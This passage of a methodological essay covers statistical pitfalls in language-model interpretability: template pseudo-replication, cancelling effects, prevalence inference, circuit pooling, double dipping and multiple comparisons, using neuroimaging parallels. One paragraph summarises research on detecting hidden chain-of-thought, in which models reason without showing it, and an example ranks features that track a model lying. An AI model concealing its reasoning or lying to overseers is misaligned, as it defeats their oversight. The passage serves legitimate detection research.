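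Prompts written from one template resemble repeated measurements of one rat (this parallel is an inference). They share their wording and structure, and a component may respond to those. Suppose a researcher writes k templates and fills each with m different sets of names or numbers. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of prompts from the same template, then the k × m prompts give an average as precise as that of

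k × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. The table applies this to 1,000 prompts, using the two correlations from Lazic's examples.

| Source of the 1,000 prompts | Equivalent independent prompts if ρ = 0.30 | If ρ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 template | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 templates | 33 | 12 |
| 100 templates | 270 | 118 |

Nobody can know in advance what correlation is realistic for a given component, and a researcher with only one template cannot estimate it because they have no other template to compare it with. A thousand prompts from one template may therefore provide little more information than one. As with the rats, the remedy is to average the scores within each template and compute the standard error from the spread of those averages.

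The unit to count also depends on the claim. The individual word pairs that Opiełka and colleagues used are a reasonable sample for a claim about how a model handles antonyms, but for a claim about concepts in general, their sample size is closer to seven, the number of concepts, than to 1,050.

### Effects that cancel

Even with a well-chosen sample, the average effect can be zero when many individuals have real effects. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, simulated an experiment in which 50 people each completed 500 trials. Their true effects were drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half were positive and half negative. A t-test on the group correctly found no significant average effect. Separate tests on each person found a significant effect in 32 of the 50. If nobody had an effect, only two or three of these tests would have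 been significant by chance.

Ince and colleagues do not suggest that such balanced effects are particularly common in psychology, but components with mixed effects do occur in networks. Haklay and colleagues found that opposite-sign scores at different positions in a prompt changed which edges ranked highest, and the same can happen across prompts.

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) provide a possible case in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, a study of whether language models reason without showing it. They used attribution to pick the most influential steps in the text a model generated while answering a question. They then suppressed the model's internal activity at those steps and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from suppressing other steps at matching positions. Of the 70 comparisons that showed any difference, 33 were positive and 37 negative,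 so the measure contributed little to their overall score.

This near-zero average has two possible explanations. The selected steps may have helped on some questions and hurt on others, or they may have mattered no more than the comparison steps, in which case the signs would split about evenly by chance. To tell which, a researcher would have to repeat the intervention on the same question, with small variations, and see whether the sign stays the same.

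### Why absolute values do not solve the problem

An easy way to stop scores from cancelling is to average their absolute values. This works well for describing how strongly a component affects a set of inputs, but not for testing whether the average differs from zero.

Allefeld and colleagues discovered the difficulty in studies that decode brain activity. In such studies, researchers use a classifier to predict from a person's brain activity which of two conditions they were in, such as looking at a face or a house. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Researchers used to compute the classifier's accuracy for each person, use a t-test to check whether the group average exceeded 50%, and, if it did, conclude that the effect was typical of people in general.

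A measured accuracy can fall below 50% by chance, but the true accuracy cannot, because brain activity cannot carry negative information about the condition. If the true population average is exactly 50%, then everyone's true accuracy must be exactly 50%, since no one can be below 50% to offset someone above it. The t-test's null hypothesis is therefore that no one in the population has the effect, and rejecting it shows that at least one person does.

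Simulations confirmed that this matters in practice. As people's responses to the two conditions became less consistent with one another, the t-test on accuracies became more likely to give a significant result, while an ordinary t-test on signed effects became less likely to. As Allefeld and colleagues write, "average information content is not typical information content", and the test on accuracies could be significant with high probability even when only a small minority of the population had the effect.

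The same logic applies to absolute attributions, though this is an inference. If a quantity cannot be negative and its true average is above zero, it follows only that the quantity is above zero for some inputs. Unlike decoding accuracies, absolute attributions also cannot be negative when measured, so noise alone makes their average positive. Suppose an approximate attribution method returns pure noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The absolute values then have a mean of about 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.60, so a t-test against zero with 100 inputs gives a t-statistic of about 13.

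Exact scores do not contain this noise, but almost any component changes the output slightly on almost every input, so "more than zero" is too weak a criterion. The researcher has to decide how large an effect must be to count, then measure how often it is that large.

### Estimating how many inputs show the effect

Prevalence inference estimates the share of a population that has an effect, rather than the effect's average size. Allefeld and colleagues propose calling an effect typical if a majority of the population has it, and testing the null hypothesis that the prevalence is 50% or less.

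The simplest method runs a separate test on each member of the sample and counts how many pass. Let γ be the prevalence, and let each test have a false positive rate of 5%. Members without the effect pass 5% of the time. Members with the effect pass at most 100% of the time. So the share θ of the population that would pass is at most

θ ≤ 0.05 × (1 − γ) + γ

Solving for γ gives

γ ≥ (θ − 0.05) / 0.95

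Suppose 30 of 100 inputs pass. If θ were 0.30, the prevalence would be at least 26%. But θ may be lower than the pass rate in the sample. If θ were 0.225, the chance of 30 or more passes would be about 5%, and for any smaller θ it would be lower, so 0.225 is the lower limit for θ with 95% confidence. Putting it into the formula gives (0.225 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.18. The researcher can say with 95% confidence that at least 18% of inputs in the population show the effect. That rules out all 30 passes being false positives, but it is far from showing that the effect is typical.

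The true prevalence could be much higher. If the effect were present in 60% of inputs and the test detected it in slightly less than half of those, about 30 of 100 inputs would pass. Ince and colleagues, who use the same relation in a Bayesian method, therefore define γ as the share of people who would give a true positive result in that particular experiment.

*Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* lists deep neural networks among the things the Bayesian method applies to directly, but applying it to the inputs of one network takes extra work. A person in an fMRI study completes many trials, so a researcher can test that person alone, whereas an input's exact patching score is a single number. The researcher could create repetitions by replacing the component's activity with values from many altered versions of the same input. If all 100 inputs came from one template, the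 bound of 18% would apply to that template at best.

Allefeld and colleagues developed a version for small samples, based on the weakest result in the group. Suppose the lowest accuracy among N people is m, and someone without the effect would reach m or better with probability p. If the prevalence is γ₀, the probability that all N people reach m is at most

((1 − γ₀)p + γ₀)^N

When this falls below 5%, the researcher can conclude that the prevalence is greater than γ₀. In scans of 12 people looking at pictures of different kinds of objects, the method showed that at least some people had the effect in about 27% of voxels, after correcting for the number of voxels. In about half of those, the lower limit on prevalence was 70%. The t-test on accuracies found only about 14% of voxels significant, so in this dataset the method supported stronger claims in more places.

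With 12 people, the highest lower limit this analysis could give was 70%, even if every one of them showed a very strong effect. A larger sample raises that maximum, but never to 100%. If all 100 inputs in a sample passed their tests, the simple method would give a lower limit of about 97%. Sampling can therefore support a claim about most inputs but not about every input, and the remaining 3% may include the unusual cases an auditor is worried about.

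### One circuit for two mechanisms

Even if an effect is present in every input, the model may not process every input in the same way. The standard procedure for finding a circuit assumes that it does. The procedure ranks edges by their average scores, so it returns one circuit whether or not the examples share a mechanism.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when they don't. They measured the faithfulness of a circuit as

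f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the network's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. "Circuit" means running the network with only the circuit intact, and "nothing" means replacing the activity of every component with activity from an altered prompt. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than nothing. Values outside this range are possible.

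One experiment used the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a given box. The search for a circuit was run on each task separately, then on an equal mixture of the two, and each search kept the top 5% of edges.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
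|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task failed on the other task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for them. But the circuit from the mixture worked on both, because it combined edges from the two separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both of those circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues found similar results for other pairs of tasks, other models and other attribution methods, with 88 to 99% of the edges coming from at least one of the separate circuits.

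When attribution scores are averaged across examples, an edge that matters in only half of them keeps half its score, which is usually enough to outrank edges that matter in none. The pooled circuit can therefore combine edges from different mechanisms. High faithfulness is good evidence that a circuit contains enough parts to do the task, but it is no evidence that those parts form a single mechanism. An edge used in only 2% of the examples keeps a fiftieth of its score and may well be excluded, so the pooled circuit can also leave out a rare mechanism entirely.

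Rai and colleagues tested whether the problem also arises within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks. Some prompts, for example, mentioned three people instead of two or used the passive voice instead of the active. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling error in the test prompts could explain.

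Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs across three models. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts asking for the eighth object. But in all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence, the circuits transferred both ways.

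Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the 86 one-way pairs are ambiguous. One variant may need everything the other needs and a little more, or the two may use different mechanisms that overlap. The researchers consider the seven pairs that failed in both directions their strongest evidence for different mechanisms within one task.

### Grouping the inputs first

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which divides the examples into groups that seem to use similar mechanisms before averaging, then finds a circuit for each group in the usual way. To form the groups, they recorded which edges accounted for 99% of the attribution in each example, compressed each list to 20 numbers, and applied a standard clustering algorithm.

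When the researchers mixed different tasks, every group the algorithm formed contained examples from only one task, although it had no labels. The results within single tasks were less clear. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, the algorithm always put the two variants in separate groups, and in four of the seven, different circuits clearly worked on different variants. Dividing the examples at random produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. For the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently better separated than random ones. The researchers had also told the algorithm how many variants to expect within each task, which an auditor would not normally know. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test rather than discovered mechanisms.

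### Different circuits for one mechanism

The opposite mistake is to see two circuits and conclude that there are two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and built five sets of prompts for the same task, one from each band and one that mixed them. They searched for a circuit three times on each set, with fresh prompts each time, in each of five Pythia models (a family of open language models) with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

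Most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from repeating the search, although their low overlap made them look specialised. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, meaning that they shared 37% of their combined edges, while two circuits from the same band scored 0.39. The gap between same-band and different-band scores was small in every model, though statistically reliable.

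The researchers then tested whether the edges found in only one band's circuit had effects specific to that band. They started with the edges that all five circuits shared, added those found only in one circuit, such as the one for rare words, and measured the gain in accuracy. Depending on the model, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. In all but the smallest model, the edges present in at least three of the five circuits recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

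They attribute this to redundant routes in the network. The search removes edges one at a time, and when several routes would each be enough, small differences between prompts determine which one remains.

These findings do not contradict those of Rai and colleagues. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, while Rai and colleagues changed the structure, length or subject matter of the prompts, which is more likely to require a different computation. Together, the studies show that counting shared edges settles little. The pairs that failed to transfer in either direction in Rai and colleagues' study had a median Jaccard index of 0.45, higher than the 0.37 between circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found to be interchangeable. (The studies used different search methods and circuit sizes, so the comparison is only rough.)

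### Telling the two cases apart

The first step is to measure how much circuits differ when the search is repeated on fresh prompts of the same type. In the word-frequency study, circuits from repeated searches differed a lot in their edges but had almost identical accuracy on each other's prompts. A difference in edges between two types of prompt was therefore not meaningful, but a large drop in accuracy would have been.

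Transfer tests are more informative if the researcher keeps only the edges in the circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component that appears in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points for the core that all their circuits shared. With those extra connections, almost any circuit may seem to transfer.

When a circuit fails to transfer in only one direction, that is weak evidence of a second mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so this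 explanation does not directly apply to their 86 one-way pairs, but the Pythia result shows that transfer can fail in one direction without a second mechanism.

Swapping internal states between prompts is another possible test. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the network's state at the final position of one prompt, inserted it into a prompt from a different frequency band, and checked whether the output changed to the first prompt's answer. In all but the smallest model, it did at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. However, the swap worked best near the end of the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then the state may already contain the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the network computed the two answers in different ways.

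The most direct test is to disable the suspected mechanisms separately. If disabling one set of components impairs performance on only one type of prompt, and disabling another set impairs performance on only the other, the two types depend on different components. Bayat Makou and colleagues used this test to check that their methods could detect two mechanisms at all. They trained ten small networks in which the first token of the prompt determined whether the network should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of the ten, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not recall, and disabling the MLPs (the other main type of component) did the reverse.

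They then ran the same search and transfer tests on those six networks. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, since the same tests found two mechanisms where two existed. But the search keeps or removes each edge at all positions in the prompt at once, so two bands that used the same edges at different positions would look the same.

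The small networks were also an easy case, because a single token determined which mechanism they used. Larger models may combine mechanisms within a single prompt. Rai and colleagues cite research on factual recall in which several independent mechanisms each contribute to the same answer. Sorting prompts into groups cannot separate mechanisms that are all active on every prompt.

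## Selecting and measuring on the same data

A map of 50,000 voxels or 16,384 SAE features is too large to report in full, so researchers describe only the locations that look most interesting. They usually include a number, such as how strongly the chosen region responds or how much the chosen feature differs between two sets of prompts. If that number comes from the same data that guided the choice, it will usually be too large. Neuroscientists call the mistake double dipping, circular analysis or non-independent analysis.

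### What counts as double dipping

A measured effect is the true effect plus noise. Locations selected for their high measured values tend to have large true effects, but their noise is also positive on average. A second measurement of the same locations has new noise that averages zero, so the average measured effect shrinks.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), define double dipping as using the same data both to select and to analyse the selection. It distorts the results whenever the later statistic is not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, so using data twice is sometimes harmless. For example, a researcher can select voxels that respond strongly to conditions A and B together, then test whether A and B differ, because noise that raises the sum is as likely to come from A as from B. But if the experiment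 has more trials of A than of B, the average for B is noisier, so voxels with a high sum tend to be ones where noise raised B, and B will appear stronger than A.

Suppose 16 people fill in an anxiety questionnaire and then lie in a scanner. At each voxel, the researcher correlates activity with anxiety across the 16 people. The test statistic for a correlation r among n people is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

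With 16 people, a correlation must exceed 0.74 in absolute size to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.001 (t beyond 4.14). If 10,000 voxels contain only noise, about ten will pass this threshold. Their correlations will average about 0.78 in absolute size, since none can be weaker than 0.74. In 16 new people, the correlations at the same ten voxels would scatter around zero.

A researcher could make two separate mistakes here. The first is to announce that these ten voxels are related to anxiety without correcting for multiple testing, which a stricter threshold would prevent. The second is double dipping, or reporting 0.78 as the strength of the relation, and a stricter threshold makes this worse. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of voxels, which raises the required correlation to about 0.89. Suppose a voxel's true correlation is 0.5, but noise raises its measured correlation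 above that threshold. The researcher correctly concludes that the correlation is not zero, but publishes a figure of at least 0.89. Vul and Pashler (2012), in *Voodoo and circularity errors*, call it a "bitter irony" that correcting for multiple comparisons increases the overestimation.

### A survey of correlations that looked too high

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues tried to explain some remarkably high correlations. One study of 13 people had found a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region. Another had found a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and a different region's response to angry speech.

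Such figures are surprising because noisy measures cannot be expected to correlate perfectly. The reliability of a measure is how well it agrees with itself when repeated, and the expected correlation between two measures is

observed = true × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Vul and colleagues estimated reliabilities of about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if the underlying traits were perfectly correlated, the expected figure would be only about 0.74. (It is a coincidence that this matches the threshold for 16 people.)

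Vul and colleagues collected 55 papers that reported 274 significant correlations between brain activity and a personal trait. The papers rarely explained their voxel selection, so Vul and colleagues emailed the researchers to ask whether the reported correlation came from a single peak voxel or an average, how they had chosen the voxels, and whether they had used the same data to compute the correlation. They got details for 53 papers. In 28 of these, or 53%, the researchers had computed a correlation at every voxel, kept the voxels where it was high, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

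The correlations from independent analyses centred on about 0.6, and most of the very high ones came from the 28 papers. *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) reports that 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 came from those papers. That count includes 35 correlations that a critic wanted added from one exploratory analysis, though Vul and colleagues disputed their relevance.

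To show that noise could produce such figures, they simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of random numbers. Selecting the voxels that correlated with an equally random trait and averaging their activity gave correlations of around 0.8. The scatterplots looked convincing, with points close to a line and no outliers. They also picked a set of stocks from 3,315 for its high correlation with temperature readings from a weather station in Alaska, and found a correlation of −0.87 over ten days of trading.

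Double dipping can also create a false difference between groups. One study in the survey reported that activity in the insula, a region deep in the brain, correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03), while a second region showed the reverse. The researchers had chosen the insula voxel for its correlation in men and the other voxel for its correlation in women. In each region, selection had inflated only the correlation used to choose the voxel, so random data could have produced the same pattern.

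### How far selection can distort a result

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one non-independent analysis in 57 of them, or 42%. Another 20 papers gave too little information to judge. The researchers did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion may be small and a paper's main claim may not depend on the affected analysis.

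Two demonstrations show how much the size can vary. In one, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers.

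The researchers had split the data into training and test sets too late, after already using the test data to help choose the voxels. When they kept the test data out of the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that original finding was spurious. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, which was still significant, so the original finding had been exaggerated.

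In the second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located it by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple testing, then used the same data to test whether it responded more to A than to B. The test was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, although its nominal false positive rate was 5%. The selection had located the region correctly, but at the edges it was more likely to include voxels in which noise had raised the response to A.

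### The replies

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that the survey had misdescribed what researchers do. They said a whole-brain analysis makes one inference, by testing every voxel and correcting for the number of tests, and the correlation and scatterplot only describe the voxels that passed. Lieberman, interviewed by Lehrer for *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*, compared this to finding the colleges where psychology grades are higher than sociology grades, then reporting those colleges' grades without claiming anything about the average college.

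This is a good defence of the detection. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.’s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, similarly distinguish inferring that an effect exists from estimating its size. If the correction is valid, most or all of the voxels that pass are real discoveries, and we can learn little about them from a simulation of pure noise. But the defence doesn't cover estimates of the effect's size. In the college analogy, if each college's figures come from a small sample of students, the colleges that pass will include many with lucky samples, and the gap will be smaller next year.

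Vul and colleagues replied that researchers had treated the correlations as more than descriptions. In one paper, Lieberman and his coauthors had used such a correlation to say that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in a bodily awareness measure, compared with 16% for a questionnaire. That comparison only makes sense if the 74% is an estimate of how strong the relationship is.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the bias. Lieberman and colleagues estimated it at about 0.12 from the gap between independent and non-independent correlations in the survey. This is weak evidence because the independent correlations had also been selected for size, since only large correlations reach significance in small samples and get published. Vul and colleagues knew of just one direct check, in which Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford reanalysed a dataset with independent data.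 The correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56, and the share of variation explained fell from 66% to 31%. A single reanalysis can't show how large the bias typically is.

Lieberman and colleagues also objected that the noise simulation used only 10 people, while the surveyed studies averaged 18, and that noise seldom produces a correlation of 0.8 in a sample of 18. Vul and colleagues replied that the studies reporting correlations that high averaged 12 people, and none had more than 16.

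Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. He imagined a study of 20 people that tests ten regions chosen in advance, each with a true correlation of 0.4. At a threshold of 0.005, a region needs an observed correlation of at least 0.6 to pass. On average, only 1.3 of the ten regions pass, and their observed correlations average 0.69, so the study exaggerates the effect even though the researcher chose the regions independently of the data.

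The disagreement is smaller than it looks. If Yarkoni's imaginary researcher reported all ten correlations, they would average about 0.4. The inflation comes from selecting the correlations that passed the threshold and measuring them on the same data. Sample size determines how high a correlation must be to pass, and therefore how much selection inflates the reported average. Vul and colleagues made much the same point when they compared the problem to a file drawer of unpublished results within the analysis of a single study.

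### What survived the debate

The following year, five participants in the debate with differing views, including Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Vul and Nichols, published their points of agreement in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size and that inference from non-independent analyses is never acceptable. They judged slight distortions to be common and severe errors less common. They disagreed on whether researchers should ever publish a circular estimate, but agreed that any published one should carry an explicit warning.

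So the central claim of Vul and colleagues held up. Their suggestion that many of the relationships were entirely illusory got less support, because it depends on how many studies had also failed to correct properly for multiple testing. They also conceded that they had been too casual about the limit of 0.74, which applies to the expected correlation and not to any single sample. Nichols and Poline note that with 25 people, a measured correlation of 0.9 is consistent with a true one of 0.7.

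### Choosing features by a contrast

The same selection problem arises when a researcher looks for SAE features related to some behaviour. Suppose the researcher has 50 prompts on which a model lies and 50 on which it is honest, computes each feature's average activity on both sets, and ranks 16,384 features by the difference. If a feature's activity has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is

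√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

Even if no feature is related to lying, the largest of 16,384 differences will be about four standard errors above zero, or 0.8 standard deviations. By the usual conventions in psychology, that is a large effect. On fresh prompts it would average zero. (The calculation assumes independent features with normally distributed noise. Real SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so it is only a rough guide.)

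The ranking is a reasonable way to find candidates, but quoting the 0.8 as evidence that the top feature tracks lying is a mistake, and so is plotting the same 100 prompts to show how well the feature separates them. Measuring a circuit's faithfulness on the prompts used to find it is the same mistake.

Choosing inputs can be as misleading as choosing features. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who divide neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the quiet ones became more active. Something similar could happen with a language model that samples its answers and has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. A researcher collects the questions it got wrong, intervenes on a component, and asks them again. Accuracy on those questions rises from 0% to about 50% even if the intervention does nothing. Asking them again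 without the intervention would show the same rise.

### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

Researchers often name a neuron or feature by reading the inputs that activate it most and looking for a common theme. If they then present the same inputs as evidence for the name, they are double dipping, even though the result is a description and not a statistic. Ten sentences that share some theme are not hard to find among thousands, and a reader can usually think of a theme.

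*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, showed how this can mislead in an early language model. When the researchers looked at the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, the neuron could appear to encode one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of the model's internal activity and partly to the narrow range of possible sentences that any one collection covers.

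Holding back half of the sentences from one collection would probably not have exposed this illusion, because both halves would have shown the same theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing a hypothesis on several datasets. A stronger test of a feature's name is to write the name down first, use it to predict which new inputs will activate the feature, and include inputs in the test that activate it moderately or not at all.

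### Localizers in language models

The language localizer from fMRI works on language models with little change. In *The LLM Language Network*, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) recorded how strongly each unit in 18 language models responded to sentences and to strings of nonwords, then selected the units with the largest difference in favor of sentences. Disabling those units badly damaged performance on language tasks, but disabling the same number of random units did not.

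The result of disabling the units is not circular, because the selection used responses to sentences and nonwords, while the test measured how well the damaged model did on other tasks. It would be circular to select units for their preference for sentences and then report the strength of that preference on the same sentences. The comparison with random units does not rule out that the selected units matter simply because they are more active than most. Disabling very active units might do damage whatever they respond to, so random units matched for activity would be a better control.

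### What fresh prompts cannot fix

Independent data removes the bias from a score, but the score may still measure the wrong thing. Researchers often find features by how their activity varies with a behaviour, then intervene on them. They steer the model by adding a feature's direction to its internal activity, or ablate the feature by setting its activity to zero. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that how a feature's activity varies with a behaviour does not, in general, predict the effect of intervening on that feature.

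For example, suppose two features always have equal activity on natural prompts, and the output equals that activity. One network might compute the output from the first feature, and another from the second. Both would produce identical data on every natural prompt, so no correlation, ranking or probe could tell them apart. More natural prompts would not help, because the two features would still be equal. But increasing only the second feature would change only the second network's output.

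An intervention on the network can settle the matter, and so can its gradients if the change is small. If H is the network's activity, Δ(H) the change the researcher makes and F the output, the average effect of a small change is approximately

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where ∇F(H) is the gradient of the output with respect to the activity, and E is the average over prompts. This requires one backward pass through the network per prompt.

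Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to evaluate them, so double dipping cannot explain their results. They compared the gradient formula with a linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's activity. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient formula correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probe in only 17 to 35%. The probe may have done poorly partly because it used only the last position in the prompt, and so predicted no change for a feature active only at earlier positions. Sets of features selected by the gradient formula also had larger average ablation effects on the evaluation prompts than sets selected by correlations, rank tests or probes.

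Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that one discovery method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They state that they chose this example after the main analysis, using a rule that required a contrast in the expected direction. The neuroimaging consensus recommends this kind of label, so that readers know to rely on the results over all the prompts instead.

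### Splitting the data

The most direct remedy is to select on one part of the data and measure on another. In fMRI, researchers often use odd-numbered scanning runs for selection and even-numbered runs for measurement. The measurement is unbiased for the selected locations, provided that the second part did not influence any earlier choice, including which layer to examine, which threshold to use and which prompts to discard. The second part also stops being independent if the researcher looks at the result, adjusts the selection and measures on the same data again.

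Splitting the data makes both selection and measurement noisier, but this matters less for prompts than for volunteers, because a researcher can often collect new prompts after making the selection.

Cross-fitting uses the data more efficiently. The researcher divides the inputs into, say, five parts, selects features on four, measures them on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for measurement. The average of the five measurements therefore uses every input. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the whole selection must be repeated each time. The five rounds may select different features, so the average describes how well the selection procedure works rather than how strong any one feature is.

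How to split the data depends on the claim. Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues agreed that separate runs from the same people are enough for a claim about those people, but a claim about a location in the population requires different people. If someone's brain responds unusually strongly at some location, it will do so in both odd and even runs, so selecting on the odd runs and testing on the even ones would only confirm a peculiarity of the sample.

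Prompts that share templates create the same difficulty, though this parallel is an inference. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts from four templates and splits each template's prompts evenly between selection and measurement. Each of 1,000 components has an average effect of zero across all possible templates, but its score varies with a standard deviation of 1 between templates and 1 between prompts from the same template. The researcher selects the component with the highest average score on the 500 selection prompts.

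| Where the researcher measures the selected component | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The 500 prompts used for selection | 1.63 |
| The other 500 prompts, from the same four templates | 1.61 |
| New prompts from new templates | 0 |

The split removes almost none of the bias, because nearly all of the luck in the selection came from the choice of four templates, and both halves use the same four. The researcher should instead put all of a template's inputs in the same half. Inputs that are alike for another reason, such as a common source document, should also stay together. If the claim covers several datasets or languages, each dataset or language should be kept within one half.

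### Correcting without a split

When no further data is available, a researcher can shrink the estimates instead. Lindquist and Gelman, in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging* (2009), recommend modelling all the voxels together, so that each estimate moves towards the overall average, and moves further the noisier it is. In the simplest version, where true effects vary around zero with standard deviation τ and each measurement has standard error σ, the corrected estimate is

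measured × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In the example about lying, σ was 0.2. If the true differences between features had a standard deviation of 0.1, the top feature's 0.8 would shrink to 0.16. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the model of the true effects, and Lindquist and Gelman acknowledge that realistic models are difficult to build because neighbouring voxels are correlated. SAE features would need a different model, since most may have no effect and a few may have a large one.

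Selective inference corrects the p-value by taking the selection into account. Suppose a researcher tests a location only because its score exceeded 3 standard errors, and the score turns out to be 3.5. If there were no effect, the chance of a score of at least 3.5 would be about 0.0002. But the researcher would never have tested a location that scored below 3, so the relevant question is how often a score that exceeds 3 also exceeds 3.5:

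P(score ≥ 3.5) / P(score ≥ 3) = 0.00023 / 0.00135 ≈ 0.17

Daiki Miwa, Vo Nguyen Le Duy and Ichiro Takeuchi extended selective inference to saliency maps in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023). They treat the highlighted region as a hypothesis that the network selected, and compute a p-value that accounts for that selection.

The method needs no second dataset, but it requires a mathematical description of the selection rule and of the noise in the image. It cannot correct for a researcher who browsed through maps and picked a striking one. A small p-value is evidence that the image contains a real signal in the highlighted region, but it does not show that the network would change its answer if that region were altered. Testing that requires altering the region and running the network again.

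## Testing many locations at once

Fresh data can correct an exaggerated effect size, but a researcher still has to decide which locations show an effect at all. The threshold on a p-value limits the risk of a false positive in one test, while a map involves thousands of tests. The expected number of false positives is

number of locations with no effect × threshold

Early fMRI studies commonly used an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. That is fifty times stricter than the usual 0.05, but far too lenient for a whole brain. If there is no effect in any of 50,000 voxels, it gives 50 false positives on average. Similarly, if none of 32,000 SAE features is related to a behaviour, a threshold of 0.05 gives an average of 1,600 false positives. These averages hold whether or not the tests are independent.

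### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated the problem in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then analysed the scan as they would a human's, testing each voxel for a difference between photographs and rest.

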